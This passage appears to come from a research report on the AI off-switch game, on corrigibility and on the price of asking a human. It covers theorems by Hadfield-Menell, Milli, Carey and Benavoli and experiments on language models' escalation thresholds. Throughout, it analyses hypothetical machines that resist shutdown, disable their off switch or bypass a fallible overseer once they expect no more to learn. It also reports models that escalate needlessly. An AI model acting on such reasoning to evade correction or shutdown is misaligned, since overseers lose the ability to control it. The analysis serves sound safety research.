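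One reply is that Rob shouldn't always defer if Alice's answers can be misleading. Neth accepts this if Rob's initial beliefs about her are reasonable. At 2 percent the choice hardly matters, since asking would lose only 0.32. But if Rob starts with strange beliefs, it may override Alice when she is right. Designers made the machine uncertain because they couldn't specify what people want, and Neth thinks the right initial beliefs are presumably just as hard to specify. A machine that usually defers could still do permanent damage the one time it doesn't, for example by carrying out a climate plan that turns the sky orange.

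### What obedience costs

Designers could instead make the machine follow every order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) works out what designers would lose by doing this. In the paper's model, the human gives an order at every step. The robot uses all the orders so far to estimate what the human wants, then either follows the latest order or does something else.

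A robot that always obeys can do no better than the orders it receives. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human never errs. If the human errs, a robot with a correct model of the human does better on average by sometimes disobeying. When the human is less reliable, such a robot has a larger advantage over an obedient one in the long run, but it learns more slowly because the orders are poorer evidence of what the human wants. In simulations with ten possible actions at each step, robots obeyed less as they learned, until they followed only orders to take the best action.

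This matches common sense in some cases. A self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. But the conclusion depends on the robot's model being correct, and Milli and colleagues advise that robots err on the side of obedience for now.

### How much doubt is useful

More uncertainty gives the machine a stronger incentive to wait, but a machine made as uncertain as possible would be of little use. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulation of a designer and an unknown customer, the machine was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

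Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and −20 otherwise, but the designer programs the machine to use 0.8 instead of 0.99. The human decides wrongly 10 percent of the time. The machine calculates an expected value of 6.8 for waiting for the human's decision and 4 for acting, so it waits. The true expected values are 8.89 for waiting and 9.70 for acting. Exaggerating the machine's uncertainty therefore reduces the result by 0.81 on average each time the choice comes up, mostly because the human stops good actions by mistake.

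The loss grows when the machine has several actions to choose from. A machine that ignores most of the evidence about what the human wants can't tell which action to propose, and if the human rejects a poor proposal, the machine still doesn't learn which action would have been good. In the simulations, maintaining a given incentive to wait meant losing more value as the number of possible actions rose. As with the support agent, calibration helps, because an overconfident machine is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

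### When the machine's model is wrong

A machine can be unsure only about possibilities that its model contains. Suppose a delivery robot's model of its customer includes price and speed but leaves out privacy. If the customer orders a slow, expensive delivery because it is more private, the robot's model can't explain the order, so the robot treats it as a mistake. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models lacked features that mattered to the human disobeyed more than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what matters to people should therefore err toward including extra features.

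Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys at first, for ten orders in their simulation. For each order, it checks whether the preferences that best explain that order alone would lead it to do what the human asked. A robot with a complete model should nearly always pass, because almost any single order makes sense under some set of preferences. If the robot often fails, its model probably lacks something important, and it keeps obeying. In the simulation, the test improved the results of robots with missing features and did not harm the others.

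Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a more basic fault. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the older name for assistance games.) Suppose a programming error makes the machine in the earlier example count −20 as +20. It now expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 from acting, and both outcomes count as gains, so it has no reason to let the human stop it. Wrong starting beliefs (a wrong prior) can have the same effect. If the prior gives the harmful outcome a probability of zero, no later evidence can raise it, and the machine will treat every press of the switch as a human mistake.

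In Carey's own model, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. One machine in ten has a sign error and estimates that the bad version of the risky action is worth 54. It takes that action whatever the human recommends, and keeps going when told to shut down. The −50 loss happens in 5 percent of all cases and lowers the average by 2.5, more than the gains in the remaining cases add.

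Hard-coding obedience to the shutdown command solves the problem in this simple version. The human first asks for the safe action, then shuts down any machine that ignores the request. Sound machines earn 1 and faulty ones earn 0, for an average of 0.9. But the losses return if a faulty machine can find a route that gives the human no chance to press the button.

Carey also considers rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes even sound machines shut down, so they accomplish nothing. A reward that exactly offsets what the machine expects to lose by shutting down works only if avoiding the button has some downside for the machine. If avoiding the button brings even a tiny benefit, the faulty machine will avoid the button.

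The test for missing features doesn't catch every fault either. Carey describes a machine that cannot tell two actions apart and always performs the worse one. It would still predict the human's orders perfectly and pass the test. If shutting down were the better action, it would ignore shutdown orders indefinitely. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a machine that has no incentive to remove it.

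One contributor to *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* points out that any method can fail if programmers implement it wrongly, and believes that the researchers who introduced these games never thought they had solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. This is a fair defence of the theorem, which assumes correct beliefs. But people want an off switch largely for when something else has gone wrong, and a switch that works only if the rest of the machine is sound is of limited use then.

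### When nothing is left to learn

In the off-switch game, the machine can learn about U only by letting the human decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then choose for itself. Suppose the machine in the +10/−20 example could read old messages and find out for certain whether the action is good. That would be worth 8, the same as deferring to a perfect overseer. If the overseer errs 10 percent of the time, deferring is worth only 6.8, so the machine does better by reading the messages and bypassing the overseer.

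Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. Suppose a machine thinks that one of three goals is what people really want. It starts on the first, sees that its programmers are about to shut it down, and concludes that the right goal must be one of the other two. Letting people take over may then be better than dividing its effort between those two. But it could do better still by preventing the shutdown, studying people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursuing that goal itself. It averages any doubt it can't resolve into its plans, and then behaves like a machine with a fixed goal. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to resist being switched off.

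This would do little harm if the machine reliably learned what people want. In Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute debated whether it would. Russell argued that a machine could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior had ruled out the true one. If its goal was only slightly wrong, and people got 99.9 percent of the possible benefit, he thought they would probably still be far better off than without the machine. He also pointed out that continuing to observe is an action people might object to, so unless the machine was sure that observing was harmless, it would have to propose that too and wait for an answer.

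Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain. He expects any learning rule we can currently write down to leave the machine at that point with a best guess far from what people value. Even a rule that worked would make correction unnecessary rather than make the machine allow it.

The two sides mainly disagree about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that no evidence would correct. Carey's examples suggest it could, since a single sign error is enough. They don't show how large such errors would be in practice, and Russell's more hopeful case depends on the errors being small.

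A machine can also resist shutdown because it has more to learn later. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* extends the game to 100 rounds with two possible actions. The human rejects the first action and orders a shutdown. The machine concludes that this action is bad. But the other might be good, and 99 rounds remain, so the machine stays on, skips a turn and proposes the second action. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", solves this particular problem, because a shutdown order then means that neither action is worth taking. Even without that answer, the machines in these examples usually pause or ask again and are unlikely to carry out the action the human has just rejected.

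All of these arguments concern a machine that is already trying to serve human interests. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building such a machine is a difficult open problem, and proposes a way to modify any goal so that the machine accepts being shut down or changed. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference one of five separate objectives, with weights so far apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss of deference. Overman and Bayati note that this approach doesn't require the machine to be uncertain about what people want. The machine would therefore have a reason to defer even when it was completely confident, whereas in the off-switch game complete confidence reduces the incentive to defer to zero.

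## The off-switch game with a price on asking

Waiting for the human carries no penalty in the original off-switch game, whereas escalating a support case takes somebody's time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues deliberately kept their model simple, and the extensions they suggested for later work include a penalty for disabling the switch but none for asking. Adding a penalty for asking brings the game much closer to the support agent's problem.

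### The asking range

The derivation in this section is original to this report and needs only arithmetic. Let c be the price of asking, in the same units as the value of the action. The machine incurs it whenever it waits, whatever the human answers. The price lowers the value of waiting but does not change the value of the alternatives, so the incentive to wait falls from Δ to Δ − c. The machine now defers only when Δ exceeds c.

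This holds for any belief about the action. For example, the two bell-curve beliefs from the unpriced game both have a mean of 4, but Δ is 3.05 when the standard deviation is 12 and 0.91 when it is 6. If asking is free, both machines wait. At a price of 1, the less certain machine still waits and the more certain one acts.

The rule becomes more concrete when the action has only two possible values. Suppose it is worth +g with probability p and −h otherwise, and the human never errs. (The letter g now means a gain, not an error rate.)

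| Move | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | pg − (1 − p)h |
| Wait | pg − c |
| Switch itself off | 0 |

Waiting beats acting when the harm that the human would prevent, (1 − p)h, is more than c. Waiting beats switching off when the benefit that the human would allow, pg, is more than c. Solving both conditions for p gives the range in which the machine asks:

c/g < p < 1 − c/h

Above this range, the human is likely enough to approve that the machine acts without asking. Below it, she is so unlikely to approve that the proposal isn't worth her time, so the machine switches itself off.

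In the running example, the action is worth +10 or −20 and p is 0.8, so acting is worth 4. At a price of 1, the machine asks whenever p is between 0.10 and 0.95. It therefore asks here, which is worth 8 − 1 = 7. At a price of 5, the range shrinks to between 0.50 and 0.75. Asking is then worth only 3, so the machine acts, although nothing about the action or the human has changed.

The range closes completely when c/g and 1 − c/h meet, which happens at

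c = gh/(g + h)

For payoffs of +10 and −20, this price is 200/30, or about 6.67. The limits meet at p = 2/3, where acting and switching off are both worth 0 and the human's answer is worth more than at any other p. The machine never asks at this price or above, because an answer that isn't worth the price at p = 2/3 isn't worth it at any other p.

### The support threshold again

The upper limit of the asking range, 1 − c/h, has the same form as the support agent's threshold, 1 − c/w, with the harm from a bad action (h) replacing the cost of a wrong answer (w). In both cases, the machine compares the price of involving a person with the loss it expects from acting alone.

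In the blender case, g is 10, h is 50 and c is 5, so the asking range runs from 0.50 to 0.90. Both limits match those between which the shop's agent should escalate, so the refund decision is, at least arithmetically, a priced off-switch game.

The support agent knows what the shop wants but is unsure what the customer did, whereas the machine in the game knows what the action will do but is unsure whether the human wants it. The inequality does not depend on the source of the doubt, but it does require that the person asked can settle it. That is more plausible when someone is asked about her own wishes than when an employee is looking at a file with a missing note.

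The range in which the machine asks narrows further when the human makes mistakes. If the human approves 10 percent of bad actions and stops 10 percent of good ones, the range at a price of 1 runs from about 0.27 to 0.89, instead of from 0.10 to 0.95. The price at which the machine stops asking drops from 6.67 to 5.33. A support agent likewise escalates less when employees make mistakes. But in the game a fallible human also stops some good actions, a loss that the simple support model leaves out.

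*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) derives a threshold of the same form. In its example, a warehouse robot plans to grab an item from a high shelf, and its sensors show that the bracket is about to give way. The robot doesn't know whether the operator puts safety or speed first. If she would want the grasp stopped, going ahead causes her an average loss of 840 (h), while asking causes a loss of 100 (c). Tong proves that under the best joint policy the robot asks when the probability that she would want the grasp stopped exceeds c/h, or about 0.12. So it goes ahead without asking only if it is at least 88 percent sure (1 − c/h) that she would not object.

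Tong's robot can only go ahead or ask, so there is no lower limit. The model also separates the cost of asking from the cost of stepping in, which the operator incurs only if she intervenes. The cost of stepping in is subtracted from the harm she can prevent, so if it were 40, the threshold would be 100/800, or 0.125. The result assumes that the operator understands the question as a warning.

The priced game of Overman and Bayati, by contrast, is about when to use limited oversight and involves no doubt about what people want.

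### A machine with no doubts

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove a theorem about what happens at the extreme of certainty. In their version, the human first sends the robot a message listing comparisons, such as "I prefer this recipe to that one". The robot uses these to estimate how much the human values each option. It then weighs a new proposal against the status quo, and can carry out the proposal, leave things as they are, or defer.

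Communication carries a penalty proportional to its length, and deferring requires one more unit of communication. Comparisons show which option someone prefers but not how strongly, so the penalty has no natural scale. Benavoli and colleagues set it as a fraction of what the status quo is worth to the human.

When the robot is uncertain, deferring is best if its expected value exceeds that of the best alternative by at least the expected penalty for the extra message. This is the same condition on Δ and c, derived for a robot that learns from data. When the robot is certain, deferring is never best, however small the penalty and however well the human chooses. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a human who values the off switch should not penalise messages to the robot.

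The +10/−20 example shows why. A machine that is certain the action is worth +10 gets 10 by acting and 10 − c by waiting, where c is the price of asking. If asking is free, the two options are equally good, and any price makes acting better. But this also limits what the advice can achieve, because removing the price takes away such a machine's reason not to ask without giving it a reason to ask. A machine that is indifferent between asking and acting is hardly under secure control.

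An uncertain machine, by contrast, will ask the human as long as Δ is larger than the price of asking. The theorem therefore shows only that a price destroys deference once the machine has nothing left to learn from the human.

A machine can be certain in this sense without knowing much, because many learning systems produce a single best estimate of what someone wants and no measure of how far off it might be. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which a robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons, with no price on messages. The robot that kept only a best estimate never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty deferred in some cases, and which of three tracking methods they used made little difference. The human's mistakes were enough to keep the single-estimate robot from asking. With a price on messages, it would not ask even a perfect human.

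In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon restate the result and replace the recipes with customer service. An employee of an online retailer has to decide whether to refund a defective product at once, refuse, or have the customer send it back for inspection, which costs 2 in shipping. The robot advises the employee and may suggest something better than what the employee was planning. The paper names Intercom's Fin as an example of this kind of agent. Published assistance games rarely involve refunds, but the paper uses this one only to introduce the choices. It adds the price of a message later, as a general term, and gives no threshold for refunds.

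### Failing to defer, or a good assistant?

Benavoli and colleagues treat a machine that stops asking as a danger, whereas Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), approves of the same behaviour.

In Russell's example, a robot called Robbie is considering booking an expensive hotel for Harriet. The booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 10. Explaining the plan and letting her decide has an expected value of 18, so Δ, the gain from asking, is 8. Russell then supposes Robbie knows that Harriet's time is valuable. Robbie now bothers her less when it is nearly certain what she wants, and the more valuable her time is, the more uncertain Robbie has to be before asking. Russell thinks this is how it should be, and that if Harriet hates interruptions, she shouldn't be surprised when Robbie sometimes does things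 she doesn't like.

Suppose each question lowers Harriet's payoff by 2. Robbie asks at first, because Δ is 8, which is more than 2. Later it learns more about her taste in hotels and narrows the range to between −10 and +30. The average is still 10, but Δ has fallen to 1.25, so Robbie books without asking. Harriet will dislike the hotel one time in four, by 5 on average, but she still loses less than she would by answering the question every time.

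The disagreement is over what to call the machine's move, not over the mathematics. The original game makes it hard to settle because "acting at once" covers both going ahead without asking and disabling the switch so that nobody can stop the machine. In a game with one round, both count as bypassing the human. In their first paper, Benavoli and colleagues adopt the harsher reading and describe a robot that doesn't defer as disabling its off switch, on the grounds that it will carry out its proposal. The later paper uses the milder phrase of avoiding human supervision.

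Outside the one-round game, a machine can skip a question without disabling its off switch. If a support agent pays a small refund without asking, the shop can still read the log, reverse the payment and turn the agent off. If the human in the +10/−20 example is watching anyway and can press the switch unprompted, she spends her attention whatever the machine does, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Leaving the switch alone is worth 8 to the machine and disabling it is worth 4, just as in the game where asking is free. A charge for questions can therefore give a machine a good reason not to ask without giving it a reason to disable the switch. This argument holds only if the charge applies to questions the machine asks and not to times when people step in unprompted.

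The upper limit, the confidence above which the machine acts without asking, rises with the possible harm, so a machine can skip minor questions and still ask important ones. At a price of 1, it may act unasked at 95 percent confidence if the possible harm is 20, but needs 99.95 percent if the harm is 2,000. A household robot can therefore rinse plates without asking and still ask before it sells the house.

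It is less clear whether one can rely on this. A threshold of 99.95 percent allows one error in 2,000. Suppose the machine believes it is right 99.96 percent of the time when the true figure is 99 percent. It acts without asking, which avoids a price of 1 but brings an expected harm of 20. A developer would need many thousands of comparable decisions to notice the difference, and decisions with such high stakes are rarely that common. Firms can check a support agent's calibration on ordinary refunds within days. Russell's view is persuasive where confidence can be tested this way, but the case for asking regardless of the price is much stronger where it can't.

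One way to have both is to rule out trading a shutdown order against success at the task. Benavoli and colleagues propose that the machine rank its options first by whether they respect a shutdown instruction, and compare their value for the task only among options that tie on that point. No finite gain on the task then justifies evading an instruction to stop. Nayebi's separate objectives for deference work in a similar way. But such a ranking only covers obeying an instruction that someone has already given, and doesn't settle how often the machine should ask when nobody has told it to stop.

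### More than one question

The one-round game also hides how a price behaves over time. The calculations in this part are again derivations rather than published results.

Asking can be worthwhile when one answer settles several decisions, even if it would not be for a single decision. Suppose the machine faces the same +10/−20 choice ten times, and one answer at a price of 5 settles all ten. Asking first is worth 10 × 8 − 5 = 75, whereas acting every time without asking is worth 10 × 4 = 40. For a single choice, asking would be worth only 8 − 5 = 3, less than the 4 from acting without asking.

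A machine that loses nothing by asking can ask every time, but if each question lowers its payoff even slightly, it stops asking once it knows the answer. This is an everyday example of the theorem about machines that are certain of what a person wants. Stopping does no harm if the answer was right and the person's wishes stay the same. If those wishes change, the machine will find out only if it has kept some doubt about whether the old answer still applies.

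The advantage of asking also depends on whether the machine could learn the same thing by trying. Suppose it can see from the result whether the action was good. If it acts in the first round and then uses what it has learned, it gets an average of 4 in that round and 8 in each of the other nine, for a total of 76. That is 1 more than it gets by asking first, the same margin as in the single round. Extra rounds no longer favour asking, because the machine learns the same thing either way. Acting first also carries a one-in-five chance of losing 20. That risk may be acceptable for a refund, but not for an action that can't be undone. Adding up the rounds captures this difference only if h includes everything that the mistake would rule out later.

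Long plans create a further difficulty, because splitting a plan into smaller questions can reduce human error but raises the total price of asking. Suppose the +10/−20 action is a plan with twenty steps, and a person who judges the whole plan at once gets it wrong 30 percent of the time. Asking once, at a price of 1, is worth 8 × 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 − 1 = 3.4, which is less than the 4 from acting without asking. If the machine instead asks about each step, the steps may be so simple that the person never errs, but the price of twenty questions reduces the value to 8 − 20 = −12. At this price, acting without asking is better than either option. Asking about every step becomes better than acting only when the price per question is below 0.20.

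When asking is free, a designer can compensate for a fallible overseer by giving people smaller decisions. When asking has a price, smaller decisions raise the total because they require more checks. A designer who wants people to supervise long tasks therefore has to keep the price of each check low as well as make the check easy.

### What the time costs and what the machine pays

In an assistance game the machine shares the human's payoff, so c has to equal what Harriet loses by answering. In training, though, a developer chooses the penalty for asking, k, which may differ from c. The machine then asks when p is between k/g and 1 − k/h, but the best range for the human is still between c/g and 1 − c/h.

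When k equals c, a machine with correct beliefs skips a question only when doing so is in the human's interest. When k is larger than c, it also skips questions worth asking, so it acts too readily on proposals that are probably good and gives up too early on doubtful ones. Suppose the true cost in the +10/−20 example is 1 and the charge is 5. At p = 0.8, the machine acts and earns 4 for the human, but asking would have earned 8 − 1 = 7, which is 3 more. At p = 0.4, the machine switches itself off for 0, but asking would have earned 4 − 1 = 3.

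The average loss depends on how often p falls in the affected zones. If every p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and neither the charge nor the true cost is above 6.67, the average loss per decision is

(k − c)² × (1/g + 1/h) / 2

For a charge of 5 and a true cost of 1, this comes to 1.2. The table shows the results for other charges at the same true cost.

| Charge | Share of decisions in which the machine asks | Share in which it carries out a harmful action unasked | Average value to the human |
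|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 4.00 |
| 1 | 85% | 0.1% | 4.08 |
| 3 | 55% | 1.1% | 3.78 |
| 5 | 25% | 3.1% | 2.88 |
| 7 | 0% | 5.6% | 1.67 |

The loss grows with the square of the error, as it does for an overconfident support agent. In the table, raising the charge from 1 to 5 lowers average value by 29 percent and makes harmful actions 25 times as common. A firm that tracks only average value could overlook the rise in harmful actions for some time.

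The table also shows that how good the advice not to penalise messages is depends on the true cost of asking. With no penalty, the machine asks every time. When the true cost is 1, this loses only 0.08 per decision and prevents every harmful action, which may seem a good trade to someone worried about the machine. When the true cost is 5, the human's lost time cancels the whole benefit, leaving an average value of exactly 0, whereas a machine that never asked would earn her 1.67. The formula also leaves out people's tendency to stop reading questions when they get too many trivial ones.

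Commercial incentives can push the charge for asking in either direction. A firm that pays its support staff by the hour has a reason to set it too high. Benavoli and colleagues point out that companies selling language models by usage earn more when people interact with the models often. They describe a "corporate" strategy in which a robot proposes what the human is most likely to accept, rather than what would help most, and so generates many messages over repeated use.

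A designer can also leave the charge on asking alone and add a fee for acting without asking, much like the penalty for disabling the switch that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had in mind. At p = 0.8 and a charge of 5, the machine gets 3 from waiting and 4 from acting, so any fee above 1 makes it go back to asking. But the fee also applies when the machine was right to act alone, and developers can impose it only when they know that the machine has acted.

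A better argument for setting the charge somewhat below the true cost of asking is that the designer may underestimate the harm of a bad action. Suppose the designer puts that harm at 20 when it is really 200. If the charge equals the true cost of 1, the machine acts without asking when it is more than 95 percent sure the action is good, but it should wait for 99.5 percent. At 96 percent, acting is worth only 1.6, while asking would be worth 8.6. Cutting the charge to 0.10 raises the limit to the correct 99.5 percent, even if nobody discovers the mistake. The machine will then also ask about some nearly hopeless proposals, which wastes about 0.04 per decision on average, but the higher limit saves about 0.20. A designer who suspects that the worst outcomes are worse than estimated therefore has a reason to set the charge below the true cost of the human's time.

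## Experiments on when language models act and when they ask

The way developers build language models does not guarantee that the models weigh escalation according to the formulas. Researchers have begun to test how models choose between acting and handing over to a human, and what changes that choice.

### Measuring a model's threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models, two from each of four families. The models predicted real decisions people had made: whether a guest kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. Each case came with a signal, a sentence giving the track record of a simple statistical rule. One signal was that 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan.

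In the first of two turns, the model made a prediction and explained it in a sentence. In the second, it saw its own prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person. The prompt mentioned no costs. The researchers ran 250 cases per condition and fitted a straight line relating each model's escalation rate to the accuracy given in the signal. They took the accuracy at which the line crosses 50 percent escalation as the model's implicit threshold.

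The last column of the table, derived from the formula 1 − c/w, shows how many times worse than an escalation an error would have to be for that threshold to be the best one.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
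| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100 percent means that, on the fitted line, the model escalates more than half the time even when the signaled accuracy is 100 percent. All eight models escalated less as the signaled accuracy rose, though several did so unevenly. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold.

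Since the prompt did not say how bad each outcome would be, none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a firm that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same instructions would get an agent that behaves as if errors had become one-fifth as bad.

The method assumes that a model treats the signal's stated accuracy as correct. A model that treats the signal as less accurate than stated will escalate more often at every stated accuracy, so its threshold will look high even if it weighs the consequences normally. The same difficulty arises in telling an overcharged support agent from an overconfident one.

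To estimate how confident the models were in their own predictions, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the signal that stated the accuracy. For example, if a model escalated 30 percent of cases without the signal, and had also escalated 30 percent when the stated accuracy was 85 percent, they took 85 percent as its self-estimated accuracy. The self-estimate was higher than the actual accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. The models' average self-estimates ranged from 76 to 97 percent, while their actual averages were between 75 and 80 percent.

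GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80 percent was close to its actual accuracy of 78 percent, but its self-estimate was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. A high self-estimate also didn't mean a low threshold for acting. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, 97 percent, and still escalated very readily.

A side test used moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. Six models escalated between 68 and 100 percent of the dilemmas, and seeing a signal made little difference for most of them. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju take this as a sign that the models recognise moral uncertainty, but a learned habit of caution around such topics would produce the same pattern.

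### Stating the costs

The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as an escalation, which makes 75 percent the best threshold. They also varied how much the models reasoned before answering. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model chose correctly between implementing and escalating.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
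| Signal only | 62.0 | 64.7 |
| Costs stated | 63.9 | 75.8 |
| More reasoning | 61.9 | 73.2 |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8 | 87.1 |

Being given the costs barely helped Qwen unless it could also reason about them. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, so its choices were no better overall. GPT-5-mini improved with either change, possibly because OpenAI doesn't let users turn its reasoning off completely. The runs with extra reasoning used only 50 cases per condition for both models, so small differences are weak evidence.

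Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that show how to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result is more than 1. For example, an accuracy of 80 percent and a cost ratio of 4 give 0.8, so the model should act. The trained model chose correctly every time in eleven of twelve combinations of dataset and wording, and 98.3 percent of the time in the twelfth. It was also right every time on the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

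Without the signal, the trained model's score fell to about 84 percent. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually putting it between 75 and 85 percent. Even the 84 percent score overstates the model's ability, because the test included cost ratios from 2 to 50. At a ratio of 50, the best threshold is 98 percent, so almost any plausible estimate leads the model to escalate, which is the right choice. At a ratio of 4, where the estimate matters, the trained model scored between 48 and 68 percent. The untrained model had scored 62.0 percent at that ratio with the signal.

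The training therefore taught the model how to use a probability it was given, but not how to estimate one. A support agent has to estimate how likely it is to be right, because customers' messages don't include that information.

These experiments also can't show that a model defers because it is unsure what people want. The prompt gives the costs and usually the probability, so a model that simply follows instructions will apply the rule. If the prompt sets the cost of an error at only twice that of an escalation, following instructions leads the trained model to act alone whenever the signal is above 50 percent. The machine in the off-switch game, by contrast, waits without being told any costs.

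### Learning from penalties

In the experiments on stated costs, the model only reads about the costs. Overman and Bayati include them in the reward that the agent learns from. They take an agent whose behaviour is already fixed and add a layer that controls when a person has input into the agent's decisions.

At each step the fixed agent proposes an action. The added layer chooses "play" or "ask", and the human simultaneously chooses "trust" or "oversee". The human can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the layer asks and the human oversees. Otherwise the action goes ahead, so if the layer plays, the human can't intervene even after choosing to oversee. Overman and Bayati rule out forced intervention to isolate the agent's own incentive to defer.

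The paper's main theorem concerns an agent that switches from asking to playing at one step. If the switch doesn't lower the agent's payoff, it doesn't make the human worse off either.

The theorem needs two conditions. First, there must be a single function, called a potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its behaviour. The human's payoff may differ from the potential by an extra term that depends only on what the agent does. The second condition, the ask-burden assumption, is that this extra term doesn't fall when the agent stops asking. The proof is that if the agent doesn't lose by acting instead of asking, the potential doesn't fall, and since the extra term doesn't fall either, neither does the human's payoff, which is the sum of the two.

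The link to the escalation charge becomes clear in a one-round version, which is a derivation and not part of the paper. Suppose both players share the value of the outcome, each question costs the human c, and the developer subtracts k from the agent's reward. The potential is then the value of the outcome, minus k if the agent asks. The human's extra term is k − c if the agent asks and 0 if it plays, so the ask-burden assumption requires

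0 ≥ k − c, or k ≤ c

The guarantee therefore holds as long as the agent is charged no more for asking than the true cost of the person's time. It fails in the +10/−20 example when the true cost is 1 and the charge is 5, because the agent gains 1 by acting without asking, while the person loses 3.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players the same reward, as Overman and Bayati do in their main experiments. The theorem is then obvious, since whatever the agent gains the human gains too. Overman and Bayati also prove a limit on the human's loss when the players' rewards differ by small private amounts, but this limit can be loose. In one of their grid-world tests, private penalties of up to 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99 give a limit of 200, while the penalty for stepping into lava is 50.

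A second theorem covers players with the same reward. It concerns the way of playing that has the least total asking and overseeing among those that never lead to an unsafe action. Neither player can reduce that total by changing its own behaviour without allowing unsafe actions. The designer has to specify in advance which actions are unsafe, which the machine in the off-switch game doesn't know.

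In the first grid-world test, the fixed agent had learned an efficient route before the researchers put lava across it in three places. The human could only substitute a random action that avoided the lava. Asking and overseeing each carried a penalty of 0.1. The agent stopped entering the lava within 2,500 rounds of training, and by the end the players asked and oversaw at 28.2 percent of steps, down from about half. The human did not know where the goal was, so even a poorly informed overseer can be useful if she recognises danger.

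The larger test used 144 tasks in which an assistant operates email, payment services or other software for a user whose instructions leave something out. In one, the user wants a smart lock to admit party guests from 8 p.m. but gives no end time. Claude Opus 4.5 turned each task into a short map of steps and assigned each risky step a probability and size of harm. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model then learned separately from a shared reward, one as the agent and one as the human. Each question and each act of overseeing reduced the reward by 3. In the smart-lock task, asking only at the two risky steps gives an average reward of about 21, compared with -32 for never asking and -18 for always asking.

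Before training, the agent asked at around 85 percent of risky steps and 40 to 50 percent of safe ones. Over ten training runs, it learned to ask at 99.4 percent of risky steps and only 3.9 percent of safe ones, so training removed many needless questions and added some needed ones. The model in the human role learned to oversee at 99.8 percent of risky steps and 2.7 percent of safe ones. On 30 tasks kept out of training, the average reward rose from about −20 to 8.4.

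This test is easier than it looks because no step involves a close choice between acting and asking. Safe steps carry no risk. At a risky step, the chance of harm is at least 50 percent and the harm is at least 18, so acting alone loses at least 9 on average, while the combined penalty for asking and overseeing is 6. The prompt also tells the agent to ask when a task is ambiguous, risky or uncertain. The experiment shows that two models can learn to coordinate when the penalties are accurate and the risky steps are easy to identify. It doesn't test how they behave when the expected penalties for acting and asking are close, or when the overseer is a real person who gets tired of questions.

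Overman and Bayati recover the off-switch game as the special case in which the human always oversees and can only allow the action or shut the agent down. But unlike the agent in that game, theirs asks because similar steps have led to penalties, and it would keep asking even if it knew exactly what people wanted.

### Asking what the user wants

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method built as an assistance game in ordinary language. REVOIR comes closer to the off-switch game because the assistant is unsure what its user wants.

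A user who asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street* could mean the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. REVOIR has a language model list possible meanings, five in this kind of task, and weight each by how well it fits the conversation. The model also drafts five clarifying questions. For each question, it simulates the user's reply under every meaning and estimates how good its final answer would then be. The value of asking is this estimate minus a penalty for the exchange, and the assistant asks only if that value is higher than the value of answering at once. The user sets how many words they are willing to read and write, and longer messages increase the penalty.

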